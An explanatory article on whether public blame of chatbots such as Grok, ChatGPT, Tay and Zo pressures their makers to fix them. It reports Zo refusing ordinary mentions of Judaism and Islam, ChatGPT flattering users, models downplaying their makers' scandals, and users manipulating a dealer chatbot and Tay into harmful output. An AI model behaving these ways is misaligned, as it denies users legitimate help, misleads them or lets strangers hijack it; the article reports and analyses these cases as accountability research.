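# Public blame of misbehaving chatbots as pressure on their developers

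## How complaints about a chatbot can reach the company behind it

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, which learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text. Chatbots sometimes produce insults, dangerous advice or hate speech. People then tend to condemn the chatbot by name, and the company that runs it often changes the product.

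On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. DW reported that the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, called the output of "Grok LLM" "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". xAI responded through the chatbot's own account, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). Ynetnews attributed the removal to the chatbot in its headline, *Musk chatbot Grok removes antisemitic posts after backlash*, although xAI did that work.

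Does blaming a chatbot work as a way of blaming the company behind it? And how well has it corrected the chatbot's later behavior?

Blame means holding someone or something at fault for a wrong and responding with criticism, anger or a demand for change. Its target is the party held at fault, and its addressee is the party that can hear the blame and act on it. In the ADL's statement, the target was Grok and the addressee was xAI, whose staff could read the statement and edit the product. People sometimes confuse the two. In DW's paraphrase, the ADL appealed to Grok "along with other producers" of such software, which counts the chatbot as a producer. Philosophers disagree about whether blaming a chatbot in this way amounts to blaming its maker.

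There may also be more than one company to complain to, since the developer that builds the model and the deployer that offers it to the public can be different firms. xAI is both for Grok. The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction, and Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces its definitions. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority for more than personal purposes. The two distinctions don't match exactly, since a firm that sells someone else's model under its own brand may legally count as a provider.

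### How a company sets a chatbot's behaviour

The developer first trains a base model on a large collection of text, and the choice of text affects the output. Musk tried to influence Grok's output this way when he asked X users for "divisive facts" to train it on, as Good Morning America reported.

Fine-tuning then turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT in detail. The company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model then answers prompts, the company scores the answers on several reward signals (whether they are correct, safe and liked by users), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The balance between these signals strongly affects how the model behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users'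 thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT began to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive acts.

The remaining layers sit on top of the trained model. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the company gives a chatbot before any user writes to it. It also defines the tools the model can use, as Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* explains. Filters check text and block some of it before it appears. Product limits govern who may use the chatbot, for how long and for what. They include age restrictions and caps on conversation length, such as the one Microsoft put on Bing's Sydney in 2023. OpenAI makes the same distinction between the model and these layers in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains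 that the company's written rules for behaviour cover the model, while memory, monitoring and policy enforcement also shape what a user experiences.

A company can change some of these layers much faster than others. OpenAI finished rolling out the flattering version of its model GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. Late on Sunday its staff edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A company can change filters and product limits at a similar pace. Fine-tuning is slower. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every two or three months, each with new fine-tuning. A new base model takes even longer.

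When a chatbot improves within a day or two of an outcry, the company has almost certainly edited a prompt, added a filter, restricted the product or gone back to an older version, since that is too little time to train the fault out. A deployer that rents its model from another company often has no access to the training.

### From a screenshot to a changed product

In 2023, a car dealer in Watsonville, California, shut down the chatbot on its website after people publicized its misbehavior online. Upworthy's *Software engineer tricks a car dealership chatbot*, a light but clear source, describes what happened. Chris White, a software engineer, got the chatbot, which was "powered by ChatGPT", to write computer code and posted screenshots on X. Others joined in, including Chris Bakke, who instructed it to agree to anything a customer said and then got it to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe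 worth more than $76,000 for one dollar. His post went viral, and people flocked to the site. After the shutdown, a chat function returned, apparently without the ability to negotiate.

A complaint can reach a company when someone captures a chatbot's output and it spreads to an audience and the press, so that the company suffers harm or faces a demand. Someone with the power to act then decides to do so, the company changes the product, and the chatbot behaves differently. In Watsonville, the company that deployed the chatbot suffered the harm and made the change. OpenAI, which had developed the underlying model, had no obvious reason to do anything.

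Most complaints seem to get less far than that. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) classified what followed 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of controversies over AI of all kinds. The party responsible made a public statement in 51% of the incidents. Content was removed or a product recalled in 11%, a design was changed in 11%, and a product or feature was ended in 4%. The repository draws mainly on news and similar public sources, so it misses repairs that companies never announced. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, did most of the coding and matched human coders on 87% of actions. The study found public outcry in only 9% of incidents, which seems low for a collection of controversies. The percentages count each step separately, so they don't show how many outcries ended in a redesign.

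### What makes a company act

Publicity alone often fails to make an institution give way. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) followed 43 disputes over AI systems and found that institutions weigh what they would lose by giving way against what they would lose by holding out. That calculation could matter at least as much as the complaint's visibility. Disputes ended quickly where the harm was tangible, the responsible party was clear and a cheap alternative existed. For instance, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) shut down its wellness chatbot the same year the dispute over it began.

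Several groups can impose a cost:

- Users can complain or leave. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes concern among users, AI experts and former executives before the April rollback. But users can also push the wrong way: the small group who tried the flattering version before launch had seemed to like it.
- Advertisers can leave a platform that shows the output beside their brands, and business customers can switch off a chatbot or change supplier.
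- Staff can refuse the work. Protests by Google employees ended the company's part in Project Maven, a US military programme. They failed against Project Nimbus, where, as Pi and colleagues note, Google's contract with the Israeli government did not allow it to withdraw.
- Regulators can investigate, fine or ban, and courts can award damages.
- App stores can cut off distribution. Apple removed the companion app Talkie after journalists reported that its characters had sent sexual messages to children, according to Cuthbertson (2026), in *Apple removes AI chatbot after inappropriate messages to children*.

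Some harms have no consequences for the company. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings in which US-listed companies must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before nor after the incident. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable information. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed a risk that matched the Gemini chatbot telling a student to die, but none that matched the 60–80% loss of traffic to independent Turkish media after changes to Google's search. Disclosing a risk doesn't mean fixing it, and these data cover far more than chatbots. Still, they suggest that an offensive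 answer to one identifiable person is more likely to trouble a company than a diffuse harm that can't be shown in a screenshot.

### Where the route breaks

A company can deny that anything happened. A NEDA vice-president accused a user of inventing her complaint about the chatbot, and acknowledged the problem only after scrutiny and evidence mounted. A company can also agree that the chatbot is to blame but accept no responsibility itself. When a customer complained of misleading advice, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". This defence relied on the distinction between the chatbot as the target of blame and the airline as its addressee. The defence failed, and the customer received compensation.

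People may also blame the user. In October 2026 a woman wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had told her dying mother she probably had years to live. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told Dying Mum She Had 'Years' Left* reports that her unverified account drew anger, some at the chatbot and some at the mother for having asked. The same article mentions a lawsuit by the parents of Bowen Wan, who allege that ChatGPT coached their daughter to taper off her anti-seizure medication before her death. Their suit names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A lawsuit needs a defendant that can answer in court, so it has to name the company or people behind the chatbot, whom a post about "ChatGPT" can leave out.

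The 43 disputes that Pi and colleagues studied include only cases in which people put specific demands to an identifiable party, and leave out general online discussion. The successful complaints therefore already had an addressee, so they provide little evidence about what happens when people direct their anger only at the chatbot.

Chatbots may also soften bad news about their own makers. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports a pre-registered experiment (one planned in advance) in which 21 models from seven companies discussed 206 negative news stories, using 25 prompt templates. Some models played down their own creators' controversies. One advised a user to change nothing significant about their relationship with Anthropic, its maker. The researchers chose such examples because they were extreme, so they don't show how large the effect usually is. But a person who asks a chatbot about its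 maker's scandal could become less inclined to complain.

### What counts as a correction

A surface fix stops the visible output but doesn't change how the company trains and tests its models. OpenAI's Sunday-night edit of the system prompt was a surface fix, and so was the rollback, even though it removed the flattering model completely.

A process fix changes how the company trains, tests, reviews or releases the product. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its pre-release review and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests looked good. Such a promise counts as a process fix only once the company has carried it out, and outsiders can rarely check whether it has.

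The same kind of fault can recur in a company's product after a fix. In May 2025 xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" for a Grok post that denied the Holocaust, and promised extra checks on changes to the prompt. Grok posted antisemitic content again in July. US lawmakers then wrote to xAI to ask which checks it had actually put in place (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

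Overcorrection removes acceptable behaviour along with the fault. The companion app Replika restricted erotic role-play in February 2023 after regulators raised concerns about minors, and users complained that their companions had turned cold and unrecognisable. Landes's *People Are Falling in Love With AI Chatbots* cites a study of Reddit posts in which negative sentiment about Replika rose from 13% to 38% after a major change. The company later gave some earlier users limited access to older versions. This suggests it had removed more than it needed to, though it may only have been responding to users' complaints.

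Four questions make it possible to compare one case with another:

1. Whom did the critics name: the chatbot, the company or both?
2. What did the company change, and how fast?
3. Did the fault come back?
4. What other pressure was at work?

### Cause and sequence

When a company fixes its chatbot after a public outcry, the outcry may not be the reason. One bad output can anger the public and trigger the company's own alerts within the same hour, and the staff might have made the same fix if nobody had complained.

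xAI has given both versions of its July repair. Its first statement dated its action from "being made aware of the content" and thanked the users of X for helping it to find faults quickly. In the longer account that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces, from later that week, xAI's staff themselves "observed undesired responses" on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate at once. The two can both be true. Both also come from the company, which has reason to look responsive in one and vigilant in the other. OpenAI's account of April 2025 is no easier to untangle, since it lists user feedback among the "internal signals" that its staff watched over the weekend.

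A company can also face several pressures at once. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, restricted minors' access to chats after press scrutiny and pressure from regulators, while lawsuits against it were pending. This sequence doesn't show how much public anger contributed to the restriction.

The public record overrepresents cases in which a company fixed a fault after an outcry, because these make good stories. Outcries that companies ignore soon drop out of the news, and faults that engineers repair before the public notices may never be reported. As a result, blame looks more effective than it is, and it is hard to tell how often companies act without it. Better evidence would come from internal records that show what prompted a decision, or from a comparison with similar faults that drew no public anger.

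## Whether blaming a chatbot amounts to blaming its maker

Someone who writes "Grok is antisemitic" names a chatbot and leaves out xAI, the company that makes it. There are at least three readings of how this affects xAI. On the shorthand reading, the sentence is a charge against the company, because people often use a product's name for the firm that makes it. On the escape reading, the sentence blames a program that can't be held responsible, so the company escapes blame. On the pressure reading, the speaker's meaning doesn't matter, because the blame puts pressure on xAI whenever it hurts the company and the company can change Grok.

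### The chatbot's name as shorthand

Almost everyone would understand the complaint "Windows is spying on me" as an accusation against Microsoft. On the shorthand reading, "Grok is antisemitic" likewise accuses Grok's developer, and the speaker needs no view about whether a chatbot has a mind. The Anti-Defamation League's appeal, which addressed Grok as one "producer" among others, fits this reading well.

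Blaming a chatbot can be shorthand for blaming its maker only if a company itself, and not just the people who work there, can be blamed. The philosophers Philip Pettit and Christian List argue that it can. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* defines an agent as anything that represents how things are, has goals, and can act on both. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents of this sort, which List takes as a provisional reason to believe that they are. To be fit for blame, an agent must also be able to judge its options as right or wrong and respond to those judgments, have access to the relevant information, and control its choice. A company with a working compliance department or ethics committee can meet these conditions. Pettit calls such a body "conversable", meaning that outsiders can challenge it with moral reasons and get reasons back.

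If only individuals can be at fault, some of the fault for a disaster may belong to no one. List repeats Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet nobody was legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* applies similar reasoning to Boeing, and to the British state and its health service over contaminated medical products. The reasoning also applies to chatbots. By OpenAI's account, several changes combined to produce its flattering model, and different people may well have made each of them.

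One objection is that a company responds to reasons only because its staff do. List answers that this doesn't matter as long as the company as a whole responds. Another objection is that companies are fit for blame but blaming them has no practical use, because society can get every desirable result in other ways. This objection is less convincing for chatbots, because outsiders seldom know who wrote a line of a system prompt or approved a release, and regulators and courts take months or years. In the first days after a bad output, the company is often the only party that critics can identify.

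A harder problem for the shorthand reading is that replacing "Grok" with "xAI" changes the claim. "Grok is antisemitic" describes what the chatbot writes, while "xAI is antisemitic" describes the company's outlook, for which many critics would have no evidence. They could more easily support the charge that xAI tested Grok carelessly or wrote instructions that made such posts likely. Critics who use the shorthand don't specify which of these charges they mean, so the company can choose which one to answer.

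Microsoft seems to have shifted blame to its Twitter chatbot Tay in March 2016, after Tay began posting racist messages within a day of its launch. According to the philosopher David Gunkel's radio commentary *Who's To Blame For Errant Algorithm?*, Microsoft apologized for the tweets but accepted responsibility only for failing to anticipate them. In Gunkel's view, this response left Tay at fault for the hate speech itself.

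Using a chatbot's name as shorthand for the company responsible can also point to the wrong company. If a customer of the car dealer in Watsonville had complained about "ChatGPT", the name would have stood for OpenAI, although the dealer ran the chatbot. Treating blame of a chatbot as blame of its maker is most plausible where a single firm builds, brands and runs the chatbot, as xAI does with Grok.

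### Blame on something that cannot answer

Much everyday blame is a message to the person who did wrong. In *What's the Point of Blame?* (2014), the philosopher Miranda Fricker treats this "communicative blame" as the basic form of blame and says its purpose is to bring the wrongdoer's moral understanding closer to the blamer's. Philosophers who hold such views often conclude that it makes sense to blame only those who can take in the message, for example by feeling guilt and admitting fault. Some therefore exempt psychopaths from moral blame.

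A chatbot is an even worse recipient of blame. It can produce a fluent apology on request, and some headlines have reported that "Grok apologized", but the apology doesn't change the chatbot's training or system prompt, so the next user gets the same product. If blame is a message, "Grok is antisemitic" goes to something that can't take it in, while xAI can regard itself as a bystander. Air Canada tried to use this separation between chatbot and company as a legal defense.

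The company may even have a principled excuse. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) assumes that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer is responsible for defects and hands control to the user through the operating manual, so the user is responsible for the rest. But a machine that learns while it runs can change the rules by which it acts. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The lift's maker could not have predicted or prevented this, because the lift had changed its own program since it was installed. The operator didn't choose it either. Errors are also unavoidable, since the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed, and he calls this the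 responsibility gap.

This argument applies quite well to Tay, which learned from the tweets that users sent it. It applies less well to current chatbots, which companies typically train before release and then update at intervals. What users type affects a chatbot's answers but doesn't change the underlying model as they talk to it. The company also controls the system prompt. It can't predict each answer, but it can test for kinds of answer and estimate how often they will occur. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it can't guarantee that a given machine won't err, which seems too strict. A company that expects its chatbot to praise Hitler once in every million conversations knows enough to decide whether to release it, and people can blame the company for that decision. Matthias himself allows in a footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts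 without a proper warning.

A developer's excuse that it could not have foreseen a fault gets weaker each time the fault recurs. xAI may not have foreseen Grok's Holocaust denial in May 2025, but by July it knew that Grok could produce such output and could hardly claim that this general kind of failure was unforeseeable. The responsibility gap is therefore narrowest for recurring faults, and recurrence is what matters most in judging whether a correction worked.

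List also denies that unpredictability alone absolves a manufacturer. But he thinks responsibility gaps can arise when an autonomous system does harm even though everyone involved took proper care. He compares the system's designers to the parents of an adult, who helped shape their child but aren't normally responsible for what the child does. The comparison is weak for chatbots because xAI still runs Grok and can switch it off, a kind of control that parents don't have over an adult child.

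Where a gap exists, one response is to hold the AI system itself responsible. List believes this could be right in principle, if a future system met the same conditions as a conversable company, but he doesn't claim that any existing system meets them. He also warns against blaming a thing just because nobody else is available. A hurricane can cause great damage without being at fault. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reject the comparison with companies altogether because they think companies and AI agents differ too much for one to serve as a model for the other. If they are right, a person can blame xAI and deny that Grok is at fault without contradiction.

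List's fallback is to assign liability to someone else, for instance through strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for harm even if they did nothing wrong. He argues that society should not let a company go unpunished on the grounds that "the algorithm did it". Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that such transfers of liability can plausibly fill a gap only by applying independently justified norms about group responsibility. That reply helps the shorthand reading, because it suggests that people already have the ideas they need to blame xAI for what Grok does, and that AI doesn't call for a new kind of blame.

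### Who takes the blame instead

If a chatbot can't be held responsible and its company won't accept responsibility, people may blame whoever was closest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this pattern in accidents with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

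One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed "human error". But the control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator tanks, so the operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank. The plant's managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began. In 2018, after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the local police chief suspected within days that Uber was not at fault and said the backup driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognize the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's system drove.

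Critics in a chatbot scandal usually condemn the technology, but the company can blame the chatbot's users. Microsoft first explained Tay's behavior by saying that some users had abused it. The lawyer Matt Scherer argued in *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) that blaming users is a poor general answer. Tay sent nearly 100,000 tweets in less than a day, so it could be very hard to trace what it had learned from whom. A fault may come from thousands of small contributions, some by people who didn't know they were teaching a machine. Scherer had some sympathy for the designers, since a chatbot that can't learn bad things may not learn good ones either, but he still expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption.

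Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six known patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s because of a software error. A *New York Times* headline attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake", yet the manufacturer didn't escape blame, and numerous lawsuits followed. Elish explains this partly by timing, since crumple zones are more likely to form straight after a highly publicized accident. Nearly two years passed between the first Therac-25 overdose and the publicity, and by then, after months of inquiry, the fault had already been assigned to the manufacturer.

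Whether the escape reading holds therefore depends on the circumstances. Blaming the machine is fairly harmless once someone has established who built it badly. But an outcry over a chatbot often peaks within hours, when nobody outside the company knows what went wrong. That is when the company has its best chance to blame a user, a rogue employee or the chatbot itself.

*Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) separates responsibility for an outcome from accountability, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to others. It concludes that everyone who interacted with Tay shared some responsibility for what it became, but only Microsoft had to account for what had happened and for what it would do next. Under that division, a company that shows its users were partly at fault still owes the public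 an explanation.

### Blame as a cost

According to the pressure reading, the two disputes so far, over what critics mean and what chatbots can understand, make no difference to whether public blame of chatbots puts pressure on their developers. A review that criticizes only a restaurant's soup will probably still lead the cook to change the recipe if customers stay away. Similarly, if posts about Grok threaten xAI's revenue or bring in regulators, xAI has a reason to act, whether the critics were blaming the company or sincerely believed that Grok was a bigot.

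Some accounts of blame fit this reading better than the communicative one does. Macnamara's *Taking Demands Out of Blame* summarizes several. George Sher traces blame to the belief that someone has acted badly and the wish that they hadn't. Thomas Scanlon holds that blaming someone means changing how one deals with them because they have damaged the relationship. A user who stops opening Grok in disgust does something close to what Scanlon describes. The user may feel that they have broken with Grok, but xAI loses the customer. Critics can also address their blame of Grok to bystanders, as a protest on behalf of the people its posts insulted, and bystanders can understand it.

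Blame can even change a chatbot's behaviour through the chatbot's own interface. Once OpenAI was training ChatGPT partly on users' clicks, an angry thumbs-down could make similar answers less likely in future. A chatbot can therefore be corrected without feeling anything or understanding that it did wrong, but somebody at the company has to understand the complaint, or at least have built a system that uses complaints to train the model.

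What critics say affects what will satisfy them, so the pressure reading goes too far when it treats the speaker's meaning as irrelevant. xAI can answer the complaint that Grok says antisemitic things by deleting the posts and editing a prompt, but those steps don't answer the complaint that xAI released a system it hadn't tested properly. Critics who name only the chatbot therefore make it easier for the company to stop at a surface fix. Naming only the chatbot can also reduce how much the criticism hurts the company, since an advertiser may not connect a chatbot's name with the firm that sells it.

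### An illustration of the company's incentive

This illustration uses invented numbers, not data from any real company. A chatbot has just caused a scandal, and without a fix there is a 50% chance of a repeat. Outrage over a repeat would cost $10m, of which the company would bear a share *s*. The company can choose a surface fix, which costs $0.1m and cuts the chance of a repeat to 30%, or a process fix, which costs $1.5m and cuts it to 10%. Its expected total cost is the cost of the fix plus the chance of a repeat times *s* times $10m.

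| Choice | Price of fix | Chance of repeat | Expected total, *s* = 1 | Expected total, *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | $0 | 50% | $5.0m | $2.5m |
| Surface fix | $0.1m | 30% | $3.1m | $1.6m |
| Process fix | $1.5m | 10% | $2.5m | $2.0m |

When all the outrage is directed at the company, the process fix is its cheapest choice. It costs $1.4m more than the surface fix but reduces the expected cost of outrage by a further $2m. When only half the outrage is directed at the company, that further saving falls to $1m, so the surface fix is cheaper. The process fix becomes the cheaper of the two when the company's share of the outrage, *s*, exceeds 0.7. The surface fix is worth its price once *s* exceeds 0.05, so the company will usually make at least that fix even when most of the blame goes elsewhere.

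The three readings have different implications for *s*. If everyone understands the chatbot's name as shorthand for the company, *s* is close to 1. If the blame stays with the chatbot or moves to users, *s* is low. Under the pressure reading, *s* could take any value, but the outcome depends on it. With these numbers, blame that only partly reaches the company still produces a visible correction within days, but it leaves a 30% chance of a repeat, compared with 10% when more of the blame reaches the company. An observer who looked only at the quick correction would think the blame had worked equally well in both cases.

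The model's most important omission may be that a scandal can also benefit the company. Suppose a repeat brought attention and new users worth $3m. Even with *s* = 1, the net cost of a repeat would then be $7m, and the process fix would only break even with the surface fix. If the gain exceeded $9.5m, no fix would be worth its price. A company that sells its chatbot as outspoken or uncensored may be closer to this position than one that sells to banks.

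Other omissions have the opposite effect. A process fix may prevent several scandals, but the model counts only one. If the company faced the same risk twice, the process fix would be worthwhile even with *s* = 0.5. The model also assumes the chances are known, though a company can only guess them, and it omits users who leave because a fix removed things they liked.

### What goes missing without an answer

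People who blame someone generally want more than changed behaviour. They want to know why the misbehaviour happened, and they want the party at fault to admit it and apologize. Suppose that *s* is high and the company installs a process fix without comment. The chatbot improves, so nothing is missing on the pressure reading, but the company has given no explanation, admission or apology. A chatbot can generate text in the form of all three, but it has no access to the meetings in which people decided to release it, and it can't commit the company to anything.

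Explanations have practical uses as well as moral ones. They let outsiders judge whether a repair fits its cause. Readers of OpenAI's account of its flattering model, for example, could see that editing the prompt would not be enough. Explanations depend on records. List cites Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box", which would log a system's internal state, like a flight recorder, so that investigators could reconstruct an accident. For a chatbot, a log of the company's changes to the prompt and the training would probably be at least as informative.

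When a company admits fault, people can hold it to what it said if something goes wrong again. If xAI had said nothing about Grok's Holocaust denial, US lawmakers would have had no promise of extra checks to hold it to two months later. The wording of an apology matters for the same reason, since a company that regrets only its failure to foresee an attack has promised, at most, to foresee the next one.

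Finally, a company that responds only to the threat of harm to its business has no reason to fix faults that don't pose one. It will deal with the antisemitic post in the screenshot and may ignore a similar insult in a language that few journalists read. A company whose staff accept the criticism has a reason to look for those cases too. Fricker's idea that blame should bring people's moral understanding closer together is therefore of some use even to a critic who cares only about results, provided that the blame changes the understanding of the people who build the chatbot.

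## Microsoft's Tay and Bing's Sydney

Microsoft has twice released a chatbot that embarrassed the company within days. In March 2016 Tay posted racist messages on Twitter. In February 2023 the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted some users and declared its love for another. Comparing the two cases is a rough way to test whether the blame over Tay made Microsoft more careful seven years later.

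### How users got Tay to post hate speech

Microsoft already had a successful chatbot in China called XiaoIce, which has the persona of a teenage girl. It launched in September 2014, and by late 2016 more than 40 million people a month were talking to it, according to VentureBeat. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, later wrote in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* that this success made the company wonder whether such a chatbot would do as well in a very different culture. XiaoIce's record was weak evidence that it would. As New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) points out, XiaoIce ran in a country that restricts speech more tightly, while Twitter already had a history of abuse and harassment.

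Microsoft built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. It used anonymized public data and material by professional comedians, and prepared answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a police officer put him in a chokehold. By Lee's account, the company also filtered a lot of content, ran studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested the program. On 23 March it released Tay to the public on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. CNNMoney (2016) described Tay as a single central program that learned new language from its users. A small group of users could therefore influence what everyone else saw.

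Hostile users quickly found ways to make Tay post offensive statements. Some told it to repeat after them, and it posted whatever they typed. Others manoeuvred it into agreeing with hateful statements. Not all the offensive posts were repetition. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was "made up". According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the public doesn't know whether Microsoft built in the repeating or Tay learned it, though Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* treats it as a programmed function. If Quartz is right, somebody at Microsoft chose to let strangers control what the company's account published, and a reviewer could have questioned that choice before launch. If Tay learned to do it, Microsoft can somewhat more plausibly claim that it couldn't have foreseen the problem.

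Tay sent over 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours. Some harassed particular people, including the game designer Zoe Quinn and the video game critic Anita Sarkeesian.

Many headlines blamed the chatbot. New America notes that they repeatedly called Tay a neo-Nazi or an anti-Semite, which implies a more coherent ideology than the program had. Other critics focused on the people who built it. Caroline Sinders called a bot that users can teach to be racist a "design flaw", and Quinn said that designers had failed if they hadn't asked how someone might use their product to hurt people. Researchers have since studied the coverage more systematically, but these individual examples show that the target of blame can matter. Microsoft could answer the charge that Tay was a Nazi by removing Tay, whereas Sinders's and Quinn's criticism also applied to whatever the company built next.

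### What Microsoft apologized for

Microsoft took Tay offline within a day and deleted some of the worst tweets. Its first explanations differed. In a statement to Business Insider, which Fortune (2016) quoted on 24 March, the company called Tay a machine learning project and said that some of its responses were "inappropriate" as it learned. This statement didn't mention hostile users. In another, which appears in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline*, the company blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" to abuse Tay's commenting skills. Microsoft promised adjustments in both statements but apologized in neither.

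Lee apologized on Friday 25 March. He wrote that Microsoft was "deeply sorry" for the tweets, admitted a "critical oversight" and took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". He accepted responsibility for failing to foresee one specific attack, but not for Tay's design. He wrote that the tweets didn't represent how Microsoft had designed Tay, which amounts to denying Sinders's charge, and he still attributed the episode to "a coordinated attack by a subset of people".

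He also didn't say what the vulnerability was, as BBC's *Tay* noted, so outsiders couldn't judge whether Microsoft's repair would fix it. His claim about filtering is hard to assess too. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) reports that people who build Twitter bots were astonished that Microsoft had apparently not even used a list of banned words. O'Hara worked at Microsoft Research, so the criticism didn't come only from outsiders. Perhaps Microsoft had filtered a few topics thoroughly and left out common slurs, but nobody outside the company could tell without more details.

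The apology made one promise that the public could check, which was to bring Tay back only once Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, on 30 March, Tay was tweeting again, this time about smoking marijuana in front of the police. Microsoft said that staff had "inadvertently" switched the account on during testing, according to The Star's *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter* (2016). If so, the company didn't knowingly break its promise, but the accident suggests that it still had poor control over releases a week after a scandal about the same problem.

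After this, Tay stayed offline for good. Withdrawing the chatbot kept it from repeating the fault, but also removed everything users had liked. Public embarrassment most likely prompted the withdrawal, since Microsoft acted within hours, before any regulator or court had time to intervene. The company also had a commercial worry, because its annual developer conference was due the following week and the BBC expected artificial intelligence to feature heavily there.

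### Zo and its forbidden topics

Microsoft wanted to keep making chatbots like Tay. In October 2016, David Forstrom, its director of conversational computing, told VentureBeat, "We won't back down," and called Tay "a learning experience". In December, users noticed a new Microsoft chatbot, Zo, on Kik.

Zo avoided controversy so strictly that it wouldn't tell VentureBeat's reporter how many elected representatives sit in Congress, because the question counted as politics. After three questions about the alt-right and Nazis, Zo ended the chat. It also wouldn't discuss Brexit or Black Lives Matter, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*.

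After having to withdraw Tay, which had insulted Jews, Microsoft could reasonably have its successor, Zo, refuse to discuss Nazis, but Zo also rebuffed ordinary mentions of Judaism and Islam. Quartz's reporter chatted with Zo on and off for more than a year, until July 2018, testing pairs of similar messages. When she wrote that she sometimes got bullied, Zo replied with sympathy. When she added that this was for being Muslim, it told her it had no interest in chatting about religion. A mention of church on Sunday got a friendly answer, but a mention of a bar mitzvah got a put-down. Microsoft had marketed Zo as a friend for teenagers, but Jewish and Muslim teenagers couldn't mention ordinary parts of their lives to it.

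The way word filters work helps explain this overcorrection. The simplest kind, which Schlesinger and colleagues describe, discards a message if any string of letters in it matches an entry on a list. A list that contains a slur for Pakistanis may therefore also block the name of their country. The creator of one public filter said he would accept blocking some harmless words to let fewer slurs through. Zo may have used something more elaborate. Microsoft described a mixture of machine learning, rules and human input, and declined to explain why "bar mitzvah" set off a refusal. But Quartz found that a flagged word led to the same refusal whatever the context, as it would with a word list.

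The restrictions also failed to serve their main purpose. In July 2017, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was "very violent", although Microsoft had programmed it to avoid religion and politics. Microsoft said it had acted to eliminate this kind of behavior. Zo could therefore refuse to engage with a Muslim user who mentioned her religion, yet still insult that religion itself. As a recurrence, this was more serious than Tay's accidental return, because Zo was a new product that Microsoft had built with Tay's failure in mind.

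Criticism of the overcorrection seems to have had a small effect. Shortly after Quartz asked Microsoft for comment, Zo became a little less abrupt about some terms. When a user mentioned Jews or Arabs, it now tried to change the subject before eventually leaving the conversation. Its responses to other forbidden words did not change. The timing suggests that the reporter's questions prompted the change, but Microsoft was updating Zo anyway.

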